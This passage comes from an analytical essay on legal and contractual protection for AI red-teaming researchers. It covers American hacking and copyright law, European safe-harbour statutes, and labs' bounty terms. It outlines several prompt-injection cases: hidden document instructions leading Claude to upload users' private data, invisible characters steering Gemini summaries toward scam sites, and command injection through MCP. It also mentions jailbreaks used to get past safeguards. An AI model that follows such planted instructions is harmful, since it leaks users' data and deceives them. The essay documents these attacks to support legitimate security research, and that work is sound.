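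The policy also doesn't prevent civil suits. X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 after the non-profit published critical research about hate speech on the platform. The suit included claims for breach of contract and under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A federal judge dismissed it in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, but an academic without a legal team might have given up before then.

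It is unclear how far the policy covers research on bias or harmful output. Its wording fits a test of whether a web page can hijack an agent much better than a test of whether a chatbot rates job applicants differently by race. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy had reassured security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI. A bias researcher with an ordinary account may not need the good-faith exception, because the policy separately rules out charges based only on breaking a public service's terms. The researcher faces more legal risk if the work involves getting around a suspension or if the company sues.

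### Why the Copyright Office refused an AI exemption

Researchers have also worried about copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits people from circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Applicants must show that the prohibition is hampering lawful uses of a type of work, or is likely to within the next three years. One exemption covers good-faith security research, and the Justice Department borrowed from its wording for the 2022 policy.

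In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council (a group that lobbies for legal protection for security research) and others asked for a broader exemption covering research on AI "trustworthiness", including discrimination, copyright infringement and synthetic sexual imagery. They argued that the existing security exemption might not protect someone who got a model to discriminate, since discrimination isn't obviously a security flaw. Opponents included the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. These bodies feared that an exemption for any device with AI in it would extend to disc players.

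The ruling came in October 2024, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) sets out the reasons of the Register, Shira Perlmutter. She accepted that the research was valuable and probably didn't infringe copyright, but recommended refusing the exemption because the barriers researchers faced did not come from section 1201. The petitioners had described three kinds of barrier. The table shows how Perlmutter analysed each, alongside the views of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the federal agency she had to consult.

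| Barrier | How researchers get past it | The Register's view | NTIA's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account requirements | Open a new account after a ban, or use a colleague's | Not circumvention, because the login details are valid | Opening a new account is not circumvention |
| Limits on the number of requests | Space requests out, or switch internet addresses | Probably not circumvention, and the limits don't control access to a work | Outside section 1201 |
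| Safeguards on model output | Jailbreak prompts, or further training of the model | Probably not circumvention, and the safeguards don't control access to a work | Circumvention if a jailbreak reveals the system prompt |

Perlmutter's reasoning on safeguards resembles the argument that jailbreaks fall outside the hacking law. A model's safeguards don't require the user to supply something to get in, as an access control such as a password check does, and a "near infinite variety of prompts" gets through them. The system also processes a jailbreak like any other prompt. In one study on the record, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was attacking them.

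Perlmutter then looked for research that section 1201 had prevented, and found none. One jailbreak study had excluded the Chinese chatbot Ernie from its main experiment because Baidu, which makes Ernie, suspended the researchers' account after repeated attempts. The artist Reid Southen was investigating whether the image generator Midjourney reproduced copyrighted pictures when the company banned him. He opened two more accounts, which Midjourney also banned without refunding the subscriptions, but he finished the project anyway. Perlmutter accepted that both cases were some evidence of harm to research. But she attributed the harm to the companies' control over accounts, which an exemption would not change. According to a paper that the petitioners themselves had cited, legal safe harbours "do not prevent account suspensions". Independent testers concentrated on Meta's models, according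 to the same paper, because they could download them and run them without an account that a company could close.

The petitioners had proposed to exempt research done with permission from the system's owner or operator, but a researcher who already had the lab's permission wouldn't need an exemption. NTIA suggested dropping the permission requirement. Perlmutter replied that she would have "significant reservations" about authorising research on other people's servers, partly because the companies would have to pay the high cost of running large models.

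Her point about accounts is persuasive. Even a researcher who is legally in the right can't test a closed model after the company has cut off access. Her treatment of deterrence is less convincing. She said applicants didn't necessarily need to point to a threatened lawsuit, but gave considerable weight to the lack of concrete examples. Researchers who drop a project on a lawyer's advice rarely publish an account of it, so we would expect examples to be scarce whether section 1201 deters many people or very few.

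The refusal still helped researchers, because the Copyright Office found that common research techniques don't violate section 1201. The Hacking Policy Council had asked the office to confirm this, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the finding. Perlmutter counted it as a reason against an exemption, since granting one might suggest that similar work without an exemption was illegal. But her interpretation carries less weight than an exemption would. She based it on a limited record, a court could disagree, and NTIA already disagrees about the extraction of system prompts.

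NTIA also asked Perlmutter to read the existing security exemption as covering some trustworthiness research, arguing that a biased output can be a "security flaw or vulnerability". She declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption. The Justice Department's policy uses the same phrase, so her refusal also gives bias researchers little help in interpreting that policy. Suzy Wilson, the office's general counsel, said the decision was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

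Petitions for the next round closed on 24 August 2026, and the office published its proposals on 28 October. It intends to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, so good-faith security research should stay protected until October 2030. The computer scientists Blaze and Bellovin were among those who petitioned to renew the security research exemption. The office has also grouped the requests it will consider in full into ten classes. Its summary of the notice, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2026), names only one of these, on software repair, so it is unclear from the summary whether any class covers AI research. Supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026. If nobody petitioned for an AI class by August, the next opportunity would normally come three years later.

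### Can a company authorise an intrusion afterwards?

A company can make testing lawful by permitting it in advance. Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, argued in court that a company could also make an intrusion lawful afterwards by paying a bounty for it.

In late 2016 two hackers used stolen login details to reach Uber's data in Amazon's cloud. They copied records on about 57 million riders and drivers, including some 600,000 driver's licence numbers, and demanded at least $100,000. Sullivan's team paid them $100,000 through Uber's HackerOne bounty, which normally paid no more than $10,000. The hackers signed non-disclosure agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Sullivan concealed the breach from the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating Uber over an earlier one.

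In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission and of misprision, which means concealing someone else's felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation. Sullivan appealed the misprision conviction, arguing that the agreements had authorised the hackers' access retroactively, so there had been no hacking felony to conceal. In *United States v. Sullivan* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected this argument and upheld both convictions. It held that the hackers needed authorisation when they accessed the data, and that Uber could not supply it later.

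Without the court's rule, a company that wanted to hide a breach could erase the crime by paying the intruders to sign a document, and the people whose data they had copied would have no say. The facts of this case were extreme, though, and nobody could mistake the hackers' demand for an ordinary vulnerability report.

The ruling is more awkward for honest researchers. Suppose a tester follows a flaw into a system outside the programme's scope and reports it at once, and the company pays a bounty. Under *Sullivan*, the payment doesn't make the earlier access authorised. A prosecution would be very unlikely, since the company would not want to complain and the Justice Department's policy would probably apply. But the tester would be relying on the company not to complain and the department not to prosecute. It is safer to stop at the edge of the scope and ask the company for permission to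 continue.

### Countries where the state sets the conditions

In some countries, a researcher can be protected without the company's permission. Dutch prosecutors have used published criteria since 2013 to consider whether a hacker served the public interest, went no further than necessary and lacked a less intrusive way to expose the flaw. In 2020 the Dutch researcher Victor Gevers said he had logged in to Donald Trump's Twitter account by guessing the password. The White House denied it, and Twitter said it had seen no evidence of it. Prosecutors nevertheless concluded that Gevers had got in and had met the criteria for an ethical hacker, so they brought no charges. Parliament hasn't written the criteria into a statutory defence, so Dutch researchers still have to rely on how prosecutors and courts apply them.

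Belgium put its conditions into law in 2023 and revised them in 2024. Researchers may look for vulnerabilities in an organisation's systems without its consent if they have no intent to defraud or harm and do only what is necessary and proportionate. For some bodies, such as the intelligence services, they need a prior agreement. They must send a brief report to both the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours of finding a potential vulnerability, and a full one within 72 hours. They can't publish without the agreement of the centre, which is a public agency. Participants in a lab's bounty also give up some control over publication, but to the company that sold the faulty product.

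Portugal followed in December 2025 with an amendment to its cybercrime law. It requires testers to report promptly to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and to delete any data they obtained within ten days of the repair. It also bans some methods, including phishing, installing malware and overloading a service. Testers must not seek an economic advantage beyond their normal professional pay. That condition could cause trouble for freelance bounty hunters, although a separate provision protects people who test with the owner's consent.

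These laws would help most with conventional flaws in AI products. Both countries adopted their current rules while implementing a European Union directive on cybersecurity. The directive defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product or service that a cyber threat can exploit. Under EU law, such a threat can involve possible harm to "other persons" as well as to systems and their users. A jailbreak that yields instructions for a weapon could arguably fit that definition. A chatbot that gives worse career advice to women probably wouldn't, because the harm can occur without an attack.

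These laws also don't protect researchers from liability under other countries' laws. A researcher in Brussels who probes a server in California may meet every Belgian condition and still violate American law. And because the Belgian and Portuguese provisions deal with criminal liability, they don't oblige a lab to keep the researcher's account open.

The United Kingdom has been slower to change. Its Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The Act has no public-interest defence, so a British tester needs consent from someone entitled to control access to the system. The government began reviewing the Act in 2021 after lobbying by the security industry. When members of the House of Lords tried to add a defence for researchers to a data bill in the winter of 2024–25, ministers opposed it, arguing that criminals might exploit it. By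 December 2025 the government had changed its position, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said it was working on a statutory defence for researchers who met certain safeguards. To draft a defence for AI research, the government would have to decide whether testing a model's answers counts as security research, which the American exemptions leave unresolved.

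## Who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith?

The company usually decides, unless a dispute reaches court. Anthropic's terms for its public bounty are unusually explicit about this. Anthropic "will generally presume" that researchers are acting in good faith if they follow its policy and agree to ten guidelines, but it keeps the final decision. Researchers who followed the rules therefore don't have to prove an innocent motive, but Anthropic can set the presumption aside, and its terms don't oblige it to give a reason.

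### Anthropic's clause, read closely

Some of Anthropic's guidelines are hard to meet if taken literally. Researchers must test for the "sole purpose" of finding a potential vulnerability and reporting it to Anthropic. A doctoral student who also wants a publication has a second purpose, and so does a freelancer who wants the bounty. Anthropic can hardly mean to exclude people who want the money it offers, so the guideline works only if Anthropic reads it generously.

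Anthropic also requires researchers to comply with all applicable laws. This is partly circular, because whether their testing is lawful depends largely on whether Anthropic has authorised it, and Anthropic never states in the policy that it has. A court would probably infer permission from the invitation to test. OpenAI avoided the problem in its 2024 rules by telling researchers that they were authorised to test within its policy.

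Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers, but the promise doesn't mention complaints to the police, which some other companies also promise not to make. The promise is subject to Anthropic's legal obligations, and a court could still order the company to hand over a researcher's name.

People who report jailbreaks are in a weaker position, because the safe harbour covers only research that follows the policy, and the policy excludes jailbreaks. It is unclear whether someone who emails Anthropic about one gets any protection. Participants in Anthropic's private biology bounty are better off in practice, because Anthropic gives them access to a separate version of the model for "authorized red-teaming activities". The public description of that bounty has no safe-harbour clause, but Anthropic would struggle to argue that attacks on its model were unauthorised when it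 had given someone an account to carry them out.

### Promises at OpenAI, Meta, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI based its bounty policy on model terms from disclose.io, which publishes them for any company to use. In the template, *Safe Harbor*, the company declares that research done under its policy is lawful and "conducted in good faith", and it waives conflicting restrictions in its own terms to a limited extent. A researcher who follows the rules therefore counts as acting in good faith. OpenAI's July 2024 rules also extended the safe harbour to research on "model issues", though it refused to pay for most of that research. Jailbreak researchers mostly need protection rather than payment. OpenAI withholds that protection from anyone who uses threats or extortion.

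Meta promises not to complain to the police or bring a civil suit if it determines "in its sole discretion" that the researcher complied with its terms "in all respects". It also promises not to take legal action over "clear accidental or good faith violations". The second promise probably matters more, since few people comply with a long document in all respects, but Meta doesn't mention police complaints there. Researchers who use Meta's products also remain subject to its ordinary terms, so the company could still suspend them.

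Google's general bounty rules of February 2025 contained no express promise not to sue researchers. Google advised researchers to create a separate account for testing, because it couldn't guarantee that it would restore an account it disabled over the testing. Google's generative AI use policy, however, makes an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work. Brown and Jaycox (2024), writing for Google in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, said the exception allows academics, journalists and security researchers to report vulnerabilities through the feedback buttons in Google's products. The exception could help someone studying jailbreaks, which Google's bounty excludes. But Brown and Jaycox don't explain who decides whether a project counts as scientific, so presumably Google does.

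Microsoft's promise is in a separate Legal Safe Harbor, which its *Bounty Program Guidelines* incorporate. Its *Rules of Engagement* apply the same testing rules to outside researchers and to customers who test their own cloud resources. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, promises in its own safe harbor not to take civil or criminal action, or notify the police, over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy.

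Staff at all of these companies make the first judgement, because they decide whether to sue. If a company sued under terms like disclose.io's, a judge could ask whether the researcher had followed the rules. Anthropic or Meta could argue that, under the wording of its terms, its own determination settles the matter. Courts in many American states expect a company to use such discretion honestly, so neither could invent a finding of bad faith. But a researcher might then have to show that the company was dishonest, which is much harder than showing that it was wrong.

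### What the company cannot promise

Under the law of authorisation, no company can bind prosecutors. Nor can it give permission on behalf of its customers or suppliers. Google's rules exclude customers' applications on Google Cloud and some Google-branded sites that vendors run, and Google tells researchers to check who has registered an address before testing it. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of February 2025 excluded other companies' systems "even where under an Anthropic domain". A researcher could therefore test a page with Anthropic's name in the address and have no protection if the business that ran it objected.

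GitHub has a partial solution. Before it passes details of a report to an affected third party, it tells the researcher and gets the third party to commit not to take legal action. It won't share the researcher's name without their written permission. The third party can still investigate for itself, but GitHub won't have helped it to sue. An AI lab could do the same for flaws that involve its cloud host or the businesses that use its models.

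Companies can also change their policies. Anthropic may do so at any time, and it applies the earlier policy only to vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed before the change. A researcher who is six months into a study and hasn't reported anything could have to finish it under stricter rules.

### The campaign for a safe harbour

Researchers worried about bounty terms well before ChatGPT. Amit Elazari, a legal scholar then at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed them in *Private Ordering Shaping Cybersecurity Policy* (2019). She found that many companies invited hackers to test their systems without clearly authorising the tests, which left the hackers with the legal risk. Elazari also helped start disclose.io.

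A 2017 dispute between the drone maker DJI and the researcher Kevin Finisterre shows how judging good faith could go wrong. DJI offered Finisterre $30,000 for reporting exposed keys that gave access to customers' data, but they couldn't agree on terms, and DJI's lawyers sent a letter that raised the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Finisterre gave up the money and published his account. DJI replied that he had refused its standard terms and threatened the company. Each side accused the other of bad faith, and they had no neutral person to ask.

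In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues applied this criticism to AI by examining the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. They found evidence of a process for appealing against account restrictions only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. The safe harbours they found mostly covered traditional security flaws, and Anthropic and Meta had reserved sole discretion to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

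The authors also reported that, in their own and their colleagues' experience, some researchers chose milder attacks to avoid trouble or shared findings only with people they knew. They acknowledged that this evidence came from informal discussions and left out people whom the rules had deterred altogether. The sample could therefore understate the problem, but it could also overstate it, because people who had run into trouble had more reason to join the campaign.

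Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments, one of which was a legal safe harbour. Under it, a company would treat good-faith research as authorised, waive conflicting terms, make no copyright claim over bypassed safeguards, and vouch for the researcher if someone else sued. Researchers would have to stay in scope, respect privacy, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anyone who kept to these rules would qualify, with or without a university post. Longpre and colleagues considered it most important that the company should not be the only one to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. They wanted researchers to be able to justify their actions afterwards, in court if necessary.

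Under the technical safe harbour, a company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts and would reinstate people it had wrongly suspended. It would also agree not to limit research merely because the results might hurt its interests. The proposal includes two ways to distinguish researchers from attackers. Universities and other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or the company could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Under the proposal, outsiders would ideally review those appeals.

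In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such protection. That June, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reported that several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government compelled them. It doesn't name the companies, so readers can't check the claim, but it fits what most of the labs have done since.

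### Which labs have moved

Before the proposal was public, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed the change but thought it left some doubt about which activities were protected.

A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside testers. The researchers are largely the same, so this is not independent confirmation. But the companies' documents support them on the central demand. Anthropic kept sole discretion in its policies of February 2025 and May 2026, and Meta still has the same power under its terms.

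The labs have done more to give permission to selected people. OpenAI and Anthropic now let accepted applicants try to jailbreak their models for money, which few outsiders could do in early 2024. OpenAI also selects a network of outside testers and assigns them to projects, and CyberScoop reported that some members might work as little as five to ten hours a year. These arrangements make testing safer for the people in them, but they don't answer Longpre and colleagues' objection that a company choosing its own testers can favour people it knows or agrees with.

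OpenAI's public safety bounty of March 2026 widened what researchers may report, but OpenAI promised no legal or account protection in its announcement. This matters because the bounty rewards reports of ways to evade account bans. Demonstrating one requires getting around a ban, which could make the researcher's later access unauthorised. A careful researcher would want OpenAI's written permission first.

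### HackerOne's framework for AI research

HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). The table lists the promises that adopters make in its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* and the limits of those promises.

| What the company promises | Limits |
|---|---|
| To treat good-faith AI research as authorised | Only on AI systems it owns or controls, and only if the researcher reports the work while the programme is active |
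| To exempt the research from terms of service and usage policies that would interfere with it | "On a limited basis" |
| Not to sue or report the researcher, including for bypassing technical protections | Third parties are not bound |
| To make it known that the researcher acted in good faith if someone else sues | Only if the researcher asks, and as far as the company has the information |

HackerOne's main advance is a broader definition of research. The Justice Department's policy covers testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability", whereas HackerOne adds any "unintended outcome", which much better fits a chatbot that rates job applicants differently by race. But the researcher must use the results primarily to promote the security or safety of the AI system or its users. A rejected job applicant may never have used the system, and most victims of a biological weapon made with its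 help wouldn't have either. An uncooperative company could argue that research to protect such people falls outside the definition, though a more natural reading is that a system that harms bystanders isn't safe.

HackerOne also gives examples of conduct that may not qualify as good faith, such as withholding findings until someone pays, doing unnecessary damage, or copying a system to build a competitor. It tells researchers to ask the company first if they are unsure.

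The framework protects researchers' accounts only indirectly. A company that has waived a rule for research would be inconsistent if it suspended a researcher for breaking that rule. But an automated system may still enforce the waived rule, and the company doesn't commit to restoring the account. Adopting the framework also doesn't change a programme's scope, so a company could display the safe-harbour badge and still refuse jailbreak reports.

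In its *Safe Harbor* guidance, HackerOne says a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. The two sides should try to agree and, if they can't, look to best practices and standards. HackerOne also says a company may not withdraw protection retroactively. But it names nobody to rule on what best practice requires, and a company and a researcher who disagree about good faith will probably disagree about that too. The rule against deciding alone also appears only in the guidance, not in the statement that companies adopt, so it is doubtful whether a researcher could enforce it.

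Anthropic's older disclosure programme shows that the rule may achieve little. HackerOne's records marked the programme as covered by the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, the equivalent framework for conventional security research. Yet in the programme's text, Anthropic granted protection only to people who had acted in good faith "in our sole determination". A researcher who relied on HackerOne's listing could have ended up in a dispute with Anthropic over whether the safe harbor's text or the programme's prevailed.

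It is unclear who has adopted the AI framework. HackerOne named no adopters when it launched the framework. It listed Anthropic among its customers, but that only means Anthropic uses the platform. The record for Anthropic's public bounty in May 2026 had no entry for either safe harbour, which may mean that Anthropic hadn't adopted them or just that nobody had filled in the fields.

Adoption of the older framework gives a rough idea of how widely companies will adopt the AI one. Pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found that 171 of the 590 programmes visible to one researcher's account (29%) had adopted the older framework. Pwnkit sells an automated hacking tool and hasn't released its data, so the figure needs some caution. Adoption of the AI framework is likely to be lower at first because companies have to choose it, while HackerOne now switches on the older one by default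 for new programmes.

### Suspensions and threats on record

There is little public information about labs acting against researchers. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, and that Midjourney had done so most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. Without names, dates or reasons, the companies can't respond to the allegations, and readers can't judge whether the researchers had followed the rules.

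The best-documented case is Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney repeatedly banned. Southen is one of Longpre's co-authors, so the paper is partly his own account. According to the paper, Midjourney gave no warning or justification, blocked his credit cards and email addresses, and left him with hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions. In its terms, the company also warned users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues saw this as a way to deter copyright research. Midjourney could reply that the warning was aimed at infringers, but a researcher who reproduces film stills to prove that the model can do it would have good reason to worry.

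In September 2024, Ars Technica reported that OpenAI had sent a milder warning to users who tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning, threatening by email to cut off their access to the model. One of them, Marco Figueroa, who managed a bug bounty for AI flaws at Mozilla, said he got the email after testing jailbreaks. When OpenAI released o1, it said it hid the reasoning partly so it could monitor the model's thinking and partly for competitive reasons. OpenAI could now pay a researcher for much the same kind of probing under its safety bounty.

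These cases, along with Baidu's suspension of the researchers who tested its chatbot, show that companies sometimes restrict people who are studying their models, but they can't show how often this happens or how many of the decisions were mistakes. In a talk for FAR.AI, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that less well-connected researchers also fear losing the chance of a job at the labs, so some may prefer not to complain. The companies could improve the record by publishing how many suspended users said they were researchers and how many of those got their accounts back.

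### Would an outside appeal defeat the purpose of discretion?

Companies have good reasons to want some discretion. Anyone can claim to be a researcher, including an attacker whose jailbreak failed. A company that sees an account extracting customers' data has to protect those customers immediately, without waiting for a panel to meet. It also holds the server logs, which an outsider would need to judge what happened. If the rules were completely fixed, an attacker could study them and stay just within the wording.

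Extortion is another, weaker reason. A demand for payment is usually in writing, so an outsider could recognise it as easily as the company could. The company may also have something to hide, as Uber did after its 2016 breach. An outside reviewer with access to the hackers' messages would have made that breach much harder to conceal.

Most of the other reasons justify letting a lab act first, but not letting it make the final decision. A lab could suspend an account within seconds and let someone else review the decision a month later. The reviewer could look at the logs in confidence, as courts and auditors do with other sensitive records. Under a general standard of good faith, the reviewer could also reject someone who followed the letter of the rules while plainly trying to do harm.

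A company would lose very little by allowing outside appeals over its promise not to sue good-faith researchers. It would give up only the option of suing someone whom an independent reviewer had found to be acting in good faith. It could still fix the flaw and block the account, and prosecutors could still act if they disagreed with the reviewer.

Appeals over accounts are harder because a mistake could return a dangerous tool to someone who means to misuse it. Suppose a lab suspends 10,000 accounts for attempted jailbreaks, and 100 of them belong to genuine researchers. If a tenth of the other 9,900 users also claim to be researchers, reviewers will face 990 false claims and 100 true ones. Reviewers who judge 95% of each group correctly would reinstate 95 researchers and about 50 impostors, so about a third of those reinstated would be impostors. These numbers are invented, but the same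 problem arises whenever researchers are a small minority of the people suspended.

The lab's own staff would face the same problem, so it is a reason to leave the decision with them only if they are more accurate. They might be, since they know their systems best. But they also work for a company that the research could embarrass, and an error that silences a critic harms the company less than one that lets an attacker back in.

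Registration before testing would help both kinds of reviewer. Anthropic already asks bounty researchers to use a HackerOne email address and label their traffic. An attacker could do the same, but someone who registered and described a project before the suspension is more credible than someone who mentions research only afterwards. If only 50 impostors had registered in advance, the same reviewers would reinstate two or three of them alongside the 95 researchers.

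Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre overstate their case when they argue that safety testing adds no risk because foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway. A capable intelligence agency may not need a researcher's jailbreak, but a less skilled person could copy it if it leaked. That risk is a reason to be stricter about research on biological weapons than on bias or copyright. After a successful appeal, a lab could restore a researcher's ordinary account but still require separate approval for tests involving pathogens, which would limit the damage if the reviewer was wrong to grant the appeal.

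## Who decides whether a reported flaw counts, and what may be published?

A company can accept that a researcher acted in good faith and still reject their claim about a flaw. The company that receives the report decides whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and whether someone else found it first. In most programmes, it also decides when the researcher may tell anyone else about it.

### How a company can turn a report down

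An attack counts only if it works when a reviewer tries it, but this test is unreliable because the same attack can work on a model once and fail the next time. In 2025 the independent researcher Johann Rehberger built an attack on Claude that worked on the first try and then stopped working because Claude refused to follow the planted instructions. Rehberger eventually disguised the instructions well enough to get past the refusals, according to *Claude Pirate*, a post on Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red. A reviewer who tested the earlier version might have seen it fail and closed the report.

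The reviewer must also decide whether the flaw is in scope, which for AI products often depends on whether it belongs to the software or to the model. At OpenAI, one team triages both the security and the safety bounty and can move reports between them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*, so a researcher who picks the wrong programme doesn't necessarily lose the report. Anthropic's public policy instead refers people with model problems to an email address, so a report may go no further if the reviewer puts it in the wrong category.

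Under OpenAI's 2024 terms, severity ratings usually started from Bugcrowd's standard scale. OpenAI could change a rating at its "sole discretion", but it promised a detailed explanation to anyone whose report it downgraded. A downgrade could leave a researcher unpaid, because reports in the lowest category earned nothing.

Outsiders can rarely check whether a report is a duplicate. In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that a malicious website could get Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. The programmer Simon Willison recounts in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* that Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already identified the problem internally, and has since fixed the flaw. Anthropic may well have been right, but Paul could not verify this. The company could settle such disputes by showing HackerOne a dated internal record, without publishing anything.

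A company's rejection of a report is hardest to contest when it says the product is behaving as intended, because the company knows best what it intended. Google gave this answer in November 2025 to someone who reported that its programming tool Antigravity could leak data. But Willison notes that Google's bounty page for Antigravity listed data leaks through planted instructions as "known issues" that it was working to fix and therefore wouldn't reward. Google could hardly have intended leaks that it was working to fix.

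The bounty platform mostly handles the early steps, but the company makes the final decision at every step. Tenable got its first answer from HackerOne's bot, and OpenAI took its starting rating from Bugcrowd's scale. HackerOne and Bugcrowd both let researchers ask platform staff to review a disputed report, and staff can correct a misreading or press the company for a reply. But they can't overrule a company that has reserved the decision for itself, and the company is the platform's customer. Anthropic gives an address for questions about its public policy, but no procedure for appealing a triage decision.

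### A leak from Claude that Anthropic first ruled out of scope

Rehberger's attack used a feature that let Claude run code and connect to a short list of approved internet addresses, including one of Anthropic's. Instructions hidden in a document could make Claude collect a user's private data and upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account.

Rehberger reported this through HackerOne on 25 October 2025. A reply an hour later closed the report as out of scope because it concerned model safety. Rehberger disagreed publicly, writing: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." On 30 October Anthropic confirmed that such leaks were in scope and blamed a "process hiccup". According to Techzine, it also maintained that it had already documented the risk publicly. In its documentation, Anthropic warned that Claude could be tricked into sending data to outsiders,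 and advised users to watch it and stop it if it did anything unexpected.

Anthropic accepted the report but didn't immediately fix the flaw everywhere. In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor showed that the same route worked in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, and wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's finding without remedying it. In May, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* described the Cowork leak under the heading "Risk we missed" and credited an outside report. By then Anthropic had added a filter that rejects uploads using an attacker's key. Rehberger had recommended much the same in October, suggesting that Claude be allowed to communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

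Anthropic deserves credit for reversing its first answer within five days and for later describing the failure in detail. But its claim to have documented the risk is weak. A warning that data might leak doesn't show users or engineers how it will leak, and a broad enough warning would let a company treat almost any leak as already known.

### Hidden text in Gemini

On 18 September 2025 the security company FireTail told Google that attackers could hide instructions in text by using characters that Gemini reads but screens don't display. A product review could look ordinary but contain a hidden line that made Gemini's summary recommend a scam website. Google replied that it would take no action, and FireTail published its findings, according to Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini*.

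Google reasoned that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning it works by deceiving people, and that a fix wouldn't help users, according to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. FireTail's chief executive, Jeremy Snider, replied that removing a means of deceiving people does make them safer. Snider suggested that organisations consider turning off Gemini's automatic access to Gmail and calendars until Google dealt with the problem, Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini* reported.

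Many bounty programmes, including Anthropic's, exclude social engineering, usually to stop researchers from sending fake emails to a company's staff. But in FireTail's example, Google's own product writes the misleading text, and people have more reason to trust a summary they asked for than an email from a stranger.

FireTail also found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude blocked the hidden characters, while Grok and DeepSeek did not. FireTail had a commercial reason to publicise the problem, because it had developed a way to detect such attacks. Even so, its finding that three products blocked the characters is good evidence that a defence was practical. It doesn't show that Google's rules required the company to accept the report, and FireTail could complain only to the public.

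### Command execution in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created in late 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. Applications commonly start a tool on the same computer by running a command. In April 2026, *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, by the security company OX Security, described many applications in which an outsider could influence that command to run their own programs. OX blamed the design of the official MCP software that developers build on.

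OX repeatedly asked Anthropic to change that software. Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected" and saying developers were responsible for checking what reached the command. OX told Anthropic it intended to publish, and Anthropic did not object. OX also made more than 30 reports to individual projects. Three of the ten affected products in its published list had been repaired by then.

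Several other developers agreed with Anthropic, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a security blogger's commentary. The makers of LangChain and FastMCP, which developers use to build AI applications, said that the application's author had to check the input or that the design was deliberate. Cursor said much the same, while Google said this was a known issue that it had no near-term plan to fix. The blogger took the similar answers as a sign of shallow thinking. They could also mean that Anthropic was right, although all of these companies would have had more work to do if they had accepted OX's argument. After OX's first report, Anthropic did add a warning to use this type of connection with caution.

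The project's own rules only partly address OX's concern. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* points out that a tool running on a user's computer can already execute any code, so the connection between the tool and the application can't contain it. That is a good answer to concerns about a malicious tool the user chose to install, but OX was worried about strangers choosing what to run.

Anthropic was probably right that developers can use MCP safely by never letting outsiders' text reach the command, but OX may still have been right that safer official software would prevent many of them from making that mistake. The decision wasn't Anthropic's alone by the time of the dispute, because the company had given MCP to a body under the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical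 remote code execution vulnerability*.

### The disputed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5

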